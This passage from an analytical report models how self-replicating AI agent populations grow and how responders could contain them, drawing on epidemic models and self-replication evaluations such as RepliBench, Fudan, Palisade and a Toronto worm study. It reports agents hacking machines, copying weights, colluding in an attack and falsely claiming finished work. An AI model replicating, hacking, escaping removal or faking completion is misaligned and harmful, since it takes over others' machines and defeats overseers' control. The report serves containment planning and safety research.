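Each fit uses only three data points, and OpenAI published neither the number of trials nor the margins of error. Many other curves would fit equally well and give quite different predictions for larger groups. The benchmark also doesn't test whether agents can start further agents, so even a precise estimate of β from it might be the wrong value. Crawley and Tanaka use the fits to check that the data are consistent with their model, which is about as much as three points can support.

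OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, about 625 times as many as the largest group in the security data. Evidence from other tasks covers part of the range in between. In one study that Crawley and Tanaka cite, success at reproducing software rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024 agents. Another found that coordination overhead can limit or cancel the benefit of adding agents. Nobody knows which of these results an attempt to spread would resemble. The model does not show that any current population is near a threshold.

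Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing", in which laboratories enlarge their agent populations gradually and measure at each step, in a controlled environment, how well the population can add to itself. Laboratories would need to repeat the measurements for every new generation of models, because more capable agents have a lower threshold. This would be expensive, but without it laboratories would learn the effect of a larger population only by deploying one.

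### When copies pay rent

The calculation is different for an agent that rents its compute openly. A cloud company will nearly always supply a server to a customer who can pay, so q is close to 1 and the agent's growth rate depends on how much it can pay.

Suppose a copy pays $36 a day in rent, earns $50 a day and needs $252 to start another copy. (All three figures are assumed.) Its surplus of $14 a day pays for one eighteenth of a new copy. If the population spends its whole surplus on growth, the growth rate is 14/252, or 0.056 per day, and the population doubles about every 12.5 days. With removals the general formula is

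r = (income − rent)/start-up cost − share of copies removed per day

so this population shrinks if responders remove more than 5.6% of it a day. Put another way, a copy has to survive for 18 days on average to pay for its replacement.

The doubling time is 12.5 days if copies pool their money and start a new copy whenever they have $252 between them. If each copy saves separately, it is 18 days. Pooling is faster, but Qu and colleagues point out that a shared wallet is a central point of control, because anyone who can withdraw the money can stop the copies from operating or multiplying.

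This kind of growth is very sensitive to prices because it depends on the small difference between the agent's income and its costs. If income falls from $50 to $43 a day, the surplus halves and the doubling time rises to 25 days. At $36 or less, there is no growth.

The assumed rent is close to the cheap end of the market for a single data-centre chip. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median posted price for chips released between 2020 and 2023 at $1.60 an hour in November 2026, or $38.40 a day. Better chips cost more. The H100, a chip from that group that many companies use to run large models, rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, about $66 a day, the copy in the example would lose $16 a day. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls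 5.7%* (2026) puts the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, or about $228 a day. A model that needed eight H100s would have to earn over $500 a day before it could save anything.

Rentable compute can also be scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a shortage of rentable GPUs in 2026, with H100 rental prices up 40%. A growing population of agents would bid against AI companies and their customers for the same machines.

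There is less evidence about income. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day, which would not cover even the assumed rent. They also cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects in which the best agents completed only 2.5% to a professional standard, though models have improved a great deal since then. They argue that an agent could survive without being good at paid work in general, by relying on a narrow speciality or occasional profitable periods. That may be true of survival, but growth requires an average surplus large enough to pay for new copies before somebody shuts down the old ones.

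Demand for a speciality is also limited. If customers will spend a total of $36,000 a day on the one service the copies sell, that income can cover the rent of at most 1,000 copies. The copies would start competing with each other for work well before they reached that number, and the surplus per copy would fall.

The most detailed test of a population that pays its own rent involves no AI. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a program that shares freely licensed videos from a rented server. Every twelve hours, the program extends its lease, rents another server for a new instance of itself, or does nothing. An instance about to run out of money sends what is left to the surviving instance with the most money. The real program ran on a simulated server market where each server cost €3.27 a day.

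In one run the first program received €10,000 and the population earned nothing afterwards. The population doubled about every five days, reaching 33 programs within 25 days. The first one expired on day 49 and the last on day 153. At that rent, €10,000 buys about 3,060 days of server time, which is the total the population used. Somebody who watched only the first 25 days might have concluded that the population was self-sustaining, when it was only dividing its savings among more servers. Fast early growth is therefore weak evidence that a population can sustain itself if it might be living on a stolen or inherited lump sum.

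In a second run the programs received income, which was paused whenever their number reached 60 because the researchers' computer could not handle many more. The population stayed between about 40 and 80 for most of the 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. Dogariu and Pouwelse had set the income at ten times the rent, partly to make up for payments that their test network lost, so this run doesn't show whether such a population could earn enough to survive. Total income also rose with the number of programs, so the run did not include the competition for customers described above.

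Reproduction was uneven in the second run. About 160 of the 270 programs lived for less than 80 days, and a small number that became rich early kept the population going, somewhat as superspreaders do in an epidemic. Removing those few would have done more to shrink the population than removing the same number at random, provided that their money was removed too.

### Where the disease analogy fails

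Unlike a virus, an agent can choose its targets. If it tries the easiest machines first, q will fall as it uses them up, and an early estimate will be too high. If it learns from failed attempts, q will rise, and the estimate will be too low. A useful mutation in a virus takes weeks or months to spread from person to person, but an agent that finds a better method could send it to every other copy within minutes, so q might jump for the whole population at once. Qu and colleagues describe a fully independent agent as one that would monitor its profits, failures and bans, test changes to its methods and adopt the ones that work.

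Agents can also delay copying themselves. Most of the programs that Dogariu and Pouwelse built would not start another until they could keep about 90 days' rent in reserve. While a population is saving money, or holding back for some other reason, its growth rate is zero, and observers who measure it then cannot tell how fast the population could grow afterwards. Outbreak models have no close equivalent, because an infected person's immune system and contacts largely determine when they become infectious.

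The most useful difference for responders is that a cloud company can close an account and stop every copy running on it, whereas doctors isolate patients one at a time. All the programs in the simulation rented computing power from a single marketplace and could not switch to another. The paper lists this as a design weakness, since a price rise or a service failure would affect the whole population at once.

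Shared dependence of this sort violates the branching process's assumption that each line of descent survives or dies independently. With an R of 2.5 and copies that start others one at a time, an outbreak that starts with ten independent copies has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out by chance alone. If all ten run on the same provider's servers, and the provider has a 30% chance of noticing and removing them, the chance of extinction is at least 30%. Losing 20% of copies every round and losing all of them once every five rounds give the same average loss, but the population can survive only the first. An estimate of μ should therefore include the number of copies that a single decision can remove. The shared risk also gives an agent a reason to spread across providers, which reduces the responders' advantage.

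Finally, unlike people with influenza, copies of the agent can coordinate by dividing up the work of spreading and lending each other money when they run short. Crawley and Tanaka therefore had to take a critical population size from ecology rather than from a standard outbreak model.

### Behaviour can spread without new copies

In all these models, spread means that more copies start running. But a group of agents acting against their operators' wishes can also grow when agents that are already running join it. The group needs no new compute for these agents, since somebody else is already paying for the compute they run on.

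Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, model this second process. The work comes from Tencent's Zhuque Lab and dates from September 2026. It divides agents' working sessions into the usual four groups of an epidemic model:

- susceptible sessions, which have seen nothing unsafe
- exposed sessions, which have received an unsafe plan from another agent but not acted on it
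- infected sessions, which are following the plan and can pass it on
- recovered sessions, which have corrected themselves or which somebody has isolated or reset.

An infection changes only the text an agent is working from and leaves its weights the same. A reset can therefore clear the infection, but recovery gives no lasting immunity.

For identical agents, R0 is now the average number of others to which an infected agent passes the plan before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that each of them adopts it. If the agents run on different models, R0 is the largest eigenvalue of a table showing how readily each type infects each other type. This eigenvalue is the factor by which infections eventually multiply per generation.

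The first infection can come from an agent that goes wrong by itself. Even if this is very rare for any one decision, it can happen often in a large population. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 per decision and the decisions are independent, the chance of it happening at least once in 10,000 decisions is about 63%.

Wu and colleagues then tested how readily agents adopt an unsafe plan. They built 20 scenarios, such as approving a software release or handling medical information, and ran each in three versions. In the first, the agent received a legitimate task. In the second, it received a direct request to do something harmful. In the third, it received a history in which the harmful task was already under way and needed one more action, and it was told to continue. A model modified to refuse less wrote these histories. The researchers counted harm only if the agent itself carried out the prohibited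 action.

| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Unsafe history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% |

Agents that did harm in 0–5% of normal tasks did so in 40–95% of cases after exposure. All four were also more likely to continue a harmful task than to accept one as a direct request, although for Qwen the difference was a single scenario. Two of the models were also given shortened histories, which led to much less harm. DeepSeek did none until the history included the final, fully specified action.

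The experiment covers only one step of the process. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether an infected agent would pass the plan on or how often agents recover, so R0 remains unknown. If an agent's chance of adopting the plan equaled its measured harm rate, the plan would spread among agents like the most resistant model only if each infected agent reached more than 2.5 others on average before recovering. Among agents like the least resistant model, each would have to reach just over one. The harm rates are also uncertain because each model attempted each scenario only once in each condition, and zero cases of harm in 20 normal tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

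Agents also need a way to reach each other. Wu and colleagues examined 14 set-ups that researchers use to test agents and found that supposedly separate runs can sometimes share a network or a workspace. In one common default configuration, the team passed information between two such runs without involving a model, and switching off the network blocked the transfer. The team did not show that agents would find the connection unaided. In the Hugging Face incident, agents communicated through an unauthorised message board with roughly 1,200 participants, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

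Responders would treat behaviour spreading among existing agents differently from an agent making new copies of itself. When behaviour spreads among a company's own agents, the company knows where they are running and can reset them or cut their connections, and the number affected can't exceed the number already running. But the company may have much less time to react, because a message takes seconds to send, whereas a new copy may take days to set up or pay for.

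The spread of an unsafe plan among running agents can also start the spread of new copies, because an agent that is already running counts as a copy once it joins the plan. If the threshold were 463, a single copy could not realistically reach it, because a population that small shrinks. But if 500 agents in a deployment of 10,000 adopted the plan, the population would be above the threshold before any of them had started a new copy.

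## When does the intervention window close?

In the first example, a team that could shut down 20 copies a day lost control once there were more than 58 copies. An equation gives this limit for any team and any growth rate.

### The threshold and the deadline

Let N be the number of running copies. Without a response, the population gains rN copies a day. A team working at full capacity removes C copies a day, however many there are. The net change is

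dN/dt = rN − C

Gains equal removals when the population is

N* = C/r

Below N*, the population shrinks, and it shrinks faster as it gets smaller because fewer copies are starting others. Above N*, it grows at an increasing rate, and a response with capacity C can no longer contain it.

An outbreak that starts with one copy has e^(rt) copies after t days. The number of days it takes to reach the threshold is

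t* = ln(C/r)/r

Suppose the number of copies again doubles every two days (an r of about 0.347 per day), but the team can remove 50 copies a day. The threshold is then 50/0.347, or about 144 copies, which the population reaches on day 14.3. If somebody detects the outbreak on day 10, when there are 32 copies, the intervention window is 4.3 days. With the same four-day response delay as before, the team would start removing copies about eight hours before the window closes.

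The deadline comes much sooner if the outbreak starts with several copies. With ten copies on day 0, the population would reach 144 on day 7.7, before anyone had noticed the outbreak. If 500 agents in a large deployment joined an attempt to spread at the same time, this team would have no window to intervene.

The equation keeps r constant. Collaboration could make a larger population grow faster, which would bring the deadline forward.

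### The cost of starting late

A team that starts in time still has to finish the job. If there are N0 copies when removal starts, and N0 is below N*, clearing them takes

−ln(1 − N0/N*)/r

days. In the example, this time rises steeply near the deadline:

| Removal starts | Copies at that time | Days to clear them | Copies shut down in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 32 | 0.7 | 36 |
| Day 12 | 64 | 1.7 | 85 |
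| Day 13 | 91 | 2.8 | 142 |
| Day 14 | 128 | 6.3 | 315 |
| Day 14.3 | 142 | 12 | 600 |

At 128 copies, the population adds about 44 a day, so 50 removals a day reduce it by only about six a day at first. A team that could remove 100 a day would clear the same 128 copies in 1.7 days and would have to shut down only 169 in total. A short, intense effort therefore takes less work than a long, moderate one. (Clearing every running copy is eradication only if no reservoir of stored weights survives.)

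Suppose the team starts on day 14.5 instead, when there are 152 copies. Two days later there are 160, and the team might well believe the situation is stable, but over the next eight days the number grows to about 400.

Even this failed response helps, because without it there would be nearly 4,900 copies by then. In the long run it delays the population's growth by about eight and a half days. A response that starts on day 16, with 256 copies running, delays it by only 2.4 days. The benefit of a failed response therefore also shrinks quickly the later it starts, but a response that narrowly fails may give responders enough time to find more staff or better tools.

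### What happened when contact tracers reached their limit

Contact tracers have a removal capacity too. *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (Contreras, Dehning and colleagues, 2021) simulates COVID-19 in a country like Germany, with 80 million people. The model separates unidentified infected people from those whom testers or tracers have found and isolated. Each unidentified person infects 1.8 others on average. Tracers find 66% of the contacts of everyone who tests positive, up to a daily limit. A few infections keep arriving from abroad, so success means a stable number of cases rather than zero.

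The researchers then added 4,000 infected travellers, most of them within one week, to imitate people coming home from their summer holidays. They ran two simulations that differed only in how many new cases tracers could keep up with each day. With a capacity of 718, the number of cases rose for a while and eventually returned to its earlier level. With a capacity of only 470, cases passed the limit and the outbreak grew rapidly.

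A slightly smaller wave of 3,331 infected travellers did not overwhelm the larger tracing system. But when such a wave arrived every six weeks, the second overwhelmed it because cases were still high from the first. A second escape by an AI agent would be dangerous for the same reason if it happened during a slow clean-up of the first.

In the most worrying simulation, which had no wave of travellers, Contreras and colleagues raised the number of people each unidentified case infects from 1.8 to 2.0, just above the highest value that testing and tracing could control. Cases grew slowly for about 100 days, then reached the limit of what tracers could handle and rose sharply, although people's behaviour had not changed since the first day. Slow growth during a response is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay slow.

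These simulations use assumed tracing limits. They show that a capacity limit can produce a tipping point under realistic conditions, but not where the limit was in Germany. Contreras and colleagues recommend keeping a safety margin below the limit, since it is hard to regain control after crossing it.

### Which parameter matters most

In the example, the team starts work 0.3 days before the deadline. The table shows how much extra time the team would gain from improving each parameter with the others unchanged.

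| Improvement | Extra days from a 10% change | Extra days from halving or doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | 1.9 | 18.3 |
| Shorter detection delay | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Shorter response delay | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Larger removal capacity | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Doubling the team's removal capacity raises the threshold from 144 copies to 289, but the population doubles in two days, so the team gains only two days. Each further doubling also gains two days. The capacity needed to stop the outbreak therefore doubles every two days, from 11 removals a day on day 10 to 44 on day 14 and 355 on day 20. A team that is already behind and needs three days to double its capacity will never catch up.

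Halving the growth rate raises the threshold to 289 copies and doubles the time the population takes to reach any given size. Together, these effects move the deadline to about day 33.

The table probably overstates the benefit of slower growth, because it assumes that detection still happens on day 10. If people notice the outbreak only when there are 32 copies, slower growth also delays detection. Halving the growth rate then adds 8.3 days to the intervention window, and a 10% reduction adds 0.8 days. For large changes, slowing growth still adds the most time, but a 10% reduction in the growth rate now adds slightly less than a 10% shorter detection delay.

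Equal percentages may not be equally hard to achieve. A company could perhaps double its response team in a week by hiring contractors. Halving an agent's growth rate can be easier than it sounds, because the growth rate is the difference between gains and losses and so responds strongly to small changes in either. In the earlier example of copies working alone, reducing the success rate of their attempts from 25% to 17.5% would halve the growth rate.

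### Removal that depends on the number of copies

The ranking changes if, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model, responders remove a constant share of the copies instead of a constant number. The share might stay constant if every provider automatically scans its own servers, because more copies would then lead to more removals.

In that case, there is no threshold size. If responders remove copies at a rate h per day, the population shrinks whenever h is above r, which in the example means the average copy survives for less than 2.9 days. With an h of 0.5, the population would fall from 128 copies to one in about 32 days, and from a million to one in about 90 days. The removal and growth rates determine whether containment succeeds. Detection and response delays affect only how long containment takes and how much harm the copies do in the meantime.

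Real responses probably combine the two patterns. When there are few copies, the team's main problem is finding them, so removals rise with the number of copies. When there are many, the team is fully occupied and removals level off at C. A formula with this shape is

removals per day = hN/(1 + hN/C)

*Stability and bifurcation analysis of a SIR model with saturated incidence rate* (2015) uses the same form for medical treatment, instead of the classical assumption that treatment is proportional to the number of infected people.

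With this formula, the threshold falls from C/r to C/r − C/h. The size of the drop depends on how long copies are hard to find:

- If finding and removing a copy takes a day on average when there are few of them, the threshold is 94 copies instead of 144. The deadline is day 13.1.
- If it takes two days, the threshold is 44 copies and the deadline is day 10.9. After detection on day 10, the team would have less than a day.
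- If it takes longer than 2.9 days, the population grows from the first copy onwards, however large C is.

The simple threshold of C/r is therefore optimistic, because it assumes that a team can always find enough copies to work at full capacity. Similarly, in simulations reported in *Containment of COVID-19*, infections could grow exponentially when tracing and testing were less than 60% effective, no matter how many tests were available each day.

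Limited capacity can also make R misleading. According to *Backward bifurcation of a disease-severity-structured epidemic model with treatment* (2021), when treatment capacity is small, a large enough outbreak can persist even with an R0 below 1, though a few cases would die out. *Disease-induced resource constraints can trigger explosive epidemics* also finds that the outcome depends on the initial number of infections when recovery relies on a limited budget. So quickly eliminating ten copies in a drill would be poor evidence that responders could eliminate a thousand.

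### Scarce compute

Scarce compute changes the ranking in another way. Suppose the obtainable compute can run only 1,000 copies, and the growth rate falls steadily towards zero as the population approaches that number. With 50 removals a day, the threshold rises from 144 copies to 175 and the deadline moves from day 14.3 to about day 15.5, giving the team only about one more day.

But the population now has a maximum growth rate of about 87 copies a day, which it reaches at 500 copies, when it occupies half the available compute. A team that can remove more than 87 a day could clear the population whenever it started, so there would be no deadline.

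In general, the deadline disappears if C is greater than rK/4, where K is the number of copies that the available compute can support, so removal capacity, growth rate and available compute are equally important. Raising the capacity from 50 to 87 would remove the deadline, as would cutting either the growth rate or the available compute by just over 42%. If compute were unlimited, the same increase in capacity would delay the deadline by only 1.6 days. Responders who can't expand their team might therefore do better to make compute harder to obtain, for instance by having cloud companies check new customers more carefully.

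If the team misses the deadline, removing 50 copies a day would only weakly suppress the population instead of eradicating it. The population would level off at about 825 copies, and the team would have to keep removing 50 a day indefinitely to hold it there.

### Invasive plants

Records of weed eradication show how success has varied with the size of the infestation. In *When is eradication of exotic pest plants a realistic goal?*, a chapter of Veitch and Clout's *Turning the Tide* (2002), Rejmánek and Pitcairn analysed 53 infestations of 18 plant species that California's agriculture department tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. The department counted an infestation as eradicated if nobody found the plant there for three consecutive years.

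| Initial area (hectares) | Eradicated | Ongoing | Mean hours of work, eradicated | Mean hours of work, ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 13 | 2 | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1–1 | 3 | 4 | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1–100 | 5 | 9 | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101–1,000 | 3 | 10 | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 | 0 | 4 | – | 42,751 |

The eradication success rate falls from 87% for the smallest infestations to zero for the largest. The decline is gradual, as we would expect if growth rates varied by species and thresholds varied by infestation. Some of the ongoing projects may have succeeded later, and four very large infestations are too few to prove that eradication at that size is impossible.

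In every size class, the ongoing projects had received more hours of work than the successful ones, so extra effort does not explain the successes. This fits a threshold beyond which a team can work for years without getting closer to finishing. But the ongoing projects may have more hours simply because they have gone on for longer.

In the three successes above 100 hectares, the plants were scattered over a large area, but workers had to treat less than one hectare in each case. Success seems to have depended on the number of plants. Likewise, a few copies of an agent spread across many countries may be easier to eliminate than thousands with a single provider, as long as responders can find the scattered copies and the provider does not close all the accounts at once.

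Small infestations can also be hard to remove. New Zealand's conservation department ran 111 weed eradication programmes, and after a decade four had succeeded and 21 had stopped, according to Newswise's *Eradicating Weed Species in New Zealand Poses a Larger Challenge Than Expected*.

### When California lost the chance to stop sudden oak death

Sudden oak death, a disease of Californian forests, is one of the few outbreaks for which there is an estimate of when the intervention window closed. The disease is caused by a fungus-like microbe and has killed millions of trees since people first noticed it in 1995, though it had probably arrived around 1990. California never made a large-scale attempt to stop it.

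Cunniffe, Cobb and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling when, where, and how to manage a forest epidemic*, simulated what would have happened if it had. Their model divides the state into squares 250 metres wide and uses data on how the disease spread. In the simulated programmes, workers cut down infected and susceptible trees around known infections, up to a fixed area per year. The aim was to keep the disease out of large parts of the state, which is easier than eradicating it.

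The researchers concluded that this could have worked, in principle, if it had started by 2002, but that by 2014 it was too late. The disease then covered about 1,550 square kilometres. Clearing up to 200 more square kilometres each year, at an annual cost of at least $100 million, would have had almost no effect on the area lost by 2030. A later paper, *Optimal strategies to protect a sub-population at risk*, accepts this conclusion and looks at how to protect particular groups of trees instead.

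Starting a statewide response in 2002 would have required quick work, because scientists had named the microbe only in 2001. Cunniffe and colleagues consider 2002 the first year in which anyone knew enough about it to attempt such a response. The window was therefore open for at most about 12 years after 2002, and much of the total time had passed before anyone could act.

The choice of trees to cut mattered a lot. With a budget for 50 square kilometres a year from 2002, the median loss by 2030 was about 6,800 square kilometres if workers chose known infections at random, and 2,400 if they concentrated on the northern edge of the epidemic. When the same targeted programme started in 2014, the loss was more than 7,000 square kilometres, which amounted to a delay of seven years compared with doing nothing. Spending more of a fixed budget in the early years also helped, as in the invented outbreak.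 But Cunniffe and colleagues point out that it is hard to justify a very large expense while an epidemic is still small.

The simple threshold would have been too optimistic in this case. In the simulation without a response, the infected area grows from 1,550 to about 14,000 square kilometres between 2014 and 2030, or roughly 14% a year. Dividing 200 by 0.14 gives a threshold of about 1,450, close to the initial infected area, so the programme should have nearly halted the spread. Instead, the programme barely slowed it, probably because much of the cleared area contained healthy trees while many infections had no visible symptoms yet. An estimate of C for AI agents should similarly count only the copies that responders remove, and exclude suspicious servers they shut down that weren't running a copy.

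### From a date to a range

Nobody would know the growth rate or the removal capacity exactly during a real outbreak. Suppose the doubling time could be anywhere from 1.5 to three days and the capacity anywhere from 25 to 100 removals a day. The deadline then varies as follows:

| Doubling time | 25 removals a day | 50 removals a day | 100 removals a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 days | Day 8.6 | Day 10.1 | Day 11.6 |
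| 2 days | Day 12.3 | Day 14.3 | Day 16.3 |
| 3 days | Day 20.3 | Day 23.3 | Day 26.3 |

If the doubling time is uncertain by a factor of two, the deadline can shift by 13 days at 50 removals a day. If removal capacity is uncertain by a factor of four, the deadline can shift by only four days when the doubling time is two days. Measuring growth is therefore more useful than measuring capacity, at least at first.

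The range is wide but can still guide a decision. If all nine combinations were equally likely, a response that started on day 14 would be in time in five of the nine cases, and one that started on day 10 would be in time in eight. Somebody who planned around the central estimate of day 14.3 would unknowingly take a nearly one in two risk of being too late.

Published estimates have similarly wide ranges. Contreras and colleagues put the highest controllable reproduction number at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.42 to 2.70. For one programme starting in 2002, Cunniffe and colleagues put the loss by 2030 at between 1,100 and 17,100 square kilometres, so the programme might have prevented nearly all the damage or very little of it.

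Vyska and Gilligan (2016), in *Complex Dynamical Behaviour in an Epidemic Model with Control*, found that an epidemic with a limited control budget can have several stable outcomes, and that random events can move it from one to another. If copying and removal both happen at random times in the invented outbreak, the team would succeed about 92% of the time if it started when there were 128 copies, 52% at 144 and 10% at 160. The population grows from 128 to 160 in about 15 hours, so chance matters only very close to the deadline.

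Luck has a much larger effect at the beginning, when one copy may take a long time to start a second. Even if the average doubling time were known to be two days, nine outbreaks in ten would reach 144 copies between about day 11 and day 23. Growth becomes more regular as the number of copies increases, so going from 32 copies to 144 would usually take between 3.5 and 5.3 days.

Responders should therefore calculate the deadline from the number of copies running at detection rather than from a guess about when the first one started. This requires an accurate count. If they have found 32 copies but another 96 are running, they have about eight hours, not the 4.3 days they would calculate from 32 copies.

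## Which of the parameters do current evaluations measure?

Researchers have been testing since 2023 whether AI models can copy themselves, and their results can replace some of the invented values in the examples above. Most of these tests were meant to help decide whether a model needs safeguards. They usually record whether an agent succeeded, and only a few record how long it took or what the new copy did next. None records how long copies survive when somebody is trying to remove them.

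R depends on how many attempts a copy makes in its lifetime and how many of them succeed. Each attempt has several stages, from finding a suitable machine to starting a working copy. Most tests cover only some of these stages, and the testers complete the others in advance.

### Tests of the separate steps

RepliBench, built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers four abilities: obtaining weights, obtaining money or compute, starting copies on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. It divides them into 20 groups of tasks and tests each group separately.

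In the first results, from 2025, the best of seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, but on only nine if we count just the hardest versions. A task counts as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that passes half the time under this rule may succeed in only 7% of its individual attempts, if the attempts are independent. The rule makes sense for a safety test, since a real agent could keep trying. But an estimate of growth needs the success rate per attempt, because each failed attempt gives people more time to remove the copy.

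AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, follows 11 of the 20 groups over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The chance of replicating is lower than this average if an agent has to complete several steps in a row. With a 60% chance at each of four steps, it would complete all four 13% of the time. With a 90% chance at two of the steps and 30% at the other two, the average would still be 60%, but it would complete all four only 7% of the time. The second case is closer to what AISI found, because models did well at obtaining compute and money but struggled to start copies on new machines and keep access to them.

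AISI uses RepliBench mainly as evidence of inability. A model that can't do one of the necessary steps probably can't replicate, but a model that can do each step separately might still fail to combine them. Failing a test doesn't always show inability either, because some models failed by claiming to have finished without doing anything, or by refusing to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

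### Setting up a copy on an accessible machine

Researchers at Fudan University tested one part of the process from beginning to end in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, giving each agent login details for a second machine and asking it to start a working copy of itself there. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the best two each succeeded in seven of ten trials. A model with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. With so few trials, seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 89%.

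Before the Fudan study, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on component tasks and concluded that the risk was minimal. The Fudan team used weaker models and got more worrying results, which they attribute partly to the software around the model. Success rates therefore depend on both the model and its software, and better software can raise them without any change to the weights.

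The trials ended after two hours for large models and 40 minutes for small ones. The researchers compare this limit to the time before a human supervisor notices the escape, so they assumed the detection delay rather than measuring it.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026), by a team led by the University of Toronto, reports a similar success rate. As part of a larger experiment, the team gave agents full access to machines with GPUs and asked them to set up both the model and the agent software. The agents succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). The rate was 94% when the new agent could rely on a model running elsewhere. The 69% figure is the better estimate for containment because it counts only independent copies. Its close match with Fudan's 70% is partly luck, since the Toronto team had built special tools for this stage.

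### The whole sequence against weak targets

Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* added the stage that the Fudan test had left out, by requiring agents to gain control of the second machine themselves before copying anything to it. The open-weight models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models instead installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. A run counted as a success if the installed model answered requests.

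The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Controlled the target | Copied the weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first hop | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second hop | 114 | 94% | 19% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third hop | 94 | 96% | 17% | 6% |
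| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, while GPT-5.4 did so in 33% of runs.

Gaining control was rarely the main obstacle. All three Claude models did it nearly every time, but they differed in the later steps. Opus 4 mostly failed to copy the weights. Opus 4.5 usually copied them, but only 6 of the 26 models it started answered a request. Fixing this last step would have raised its success rate from 16% to 70%. Models can therefore look harmless for a long time and then improve very quickly. The success rate rose from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6, which was released only nine months later.

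Palisade found that runs typically failed after the takeover because a file transfer timed out or the agent ran out of context, the amount of text a model can work with at once. An earlier benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), also lists keeping track of context among the main obstacles to persistent self-replication. Better software might fix both problems.

For the second and third hops, Palisade saved the state of a machine on which an agent had set up a copy, then tested whether that copy could set up another on a new target. Palisade's conclusion that copies mostly keep their abilities holds for gaining control, where the success rate rose. But among runs that gained control, the share that produced a working copy fell from 30% at the first hop to 9% at the second and 7% at the third. The weights were identical, so the likely causes are differences between the targets and flaws in how the previous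 agent had set up the machine. A success rate measured at the first hop may therefore overestimate the rate for later generations.

If a copy that refuses does nothing more, an estimate of R should count refusals as failures. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs at the first hop, in none at the second and in 78% at the third. Counting those refusals as failures gives success rates of 7%, 9% and 1%. The researchers tried 22 versions of the instructions, so the refusal rates depend partly on the wording.

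### What a 33% success rate implies

Palisade also ran one uninterrupted chain. Qwen3.6-27B, the model with the 33% success rate, started from a single instruction and spread across three further machines in the US, Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per hop.

These two numbers give a simple estimate of how long copies must survive for R to be above 1. If each attempt has a 33% chance of producing one new copy, copies must make more than three attempts on average before somebody removes them. Three attempts take about 2.7 hours if failed attempts take as long as successful ones and each copy makes one attempt at a time.

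The success rate comes from 48 runs, so the true value could be between 22% and 47%. The required survival time could then be between 1.9 and 4.1 hours. The 54-minute figure is even less certain because it comes from a single successful chain.

Without removals, the growth rate would be 0.37 per hour and the population would double in just under two hours. The team in the earlier example, which could shut down 50 copies a day, would lose control at about six copies, which the population would reach in less than five hours. At this speed, a response that needed a person's approval would usually come too late.

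Companies usually take far longer than those 2.7 hours to notice an intruder. Palisade cites a median of ten days, which would give each copy time for about 270 attempts, for an R of about 90. No population could sustain that R, because it would run out of machines within a day or two.

### Why the estimate fails outside the laboratory

The calculation assumes the agent always has another equally weak target. Palisade's researchers built the targets themselves, with one easy flaw in each and no defences. They also told the agent where each target was and made sure every target had a GPU large enough for the model.

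Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to spend time finding such machines. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one machine in 10,000 is suitable and that an agent needs one minute to rule out each of the others. Finding a single target would then take about a week. With a 33% chance of success at each target, a copy would have to survive for about three weeks to replace itself, instead of 2.7 hours. A tenfold change in the share of suitable machines would change this time almost tenfold, so the share matters more than the difference between a 19% and a 33% success rate.

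Nobody has measured what share of servers an agent could spread to. Palisade considers finding suitable servers the likely main bottleneck and says only a small fraction of servers on the internet have the right GPUs. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million datacentre GPUs over four years, and most of them could run the model used in their experiment. That is a rough upper limit on one kind of compute, but it doesn't include how many of these chips an agent could reach or how many sit behind good security.

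The success rate would also fall on machines with ordinary defences, though we don't know by how much. A copy that fails on a defended machine may alert somebody, whereas Palisade's agents could fail without consequences.

However, an agent might not need to break into anything. If it rents servers, it avoids both the search and the defences, and its growth rate depends on its income, as in the earlier example of copies that pay rent. Only Palisade's results for the last stages, in which the agent copies the weights and starts the model, apply to that route.

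### Why 81% is not a rate per generation

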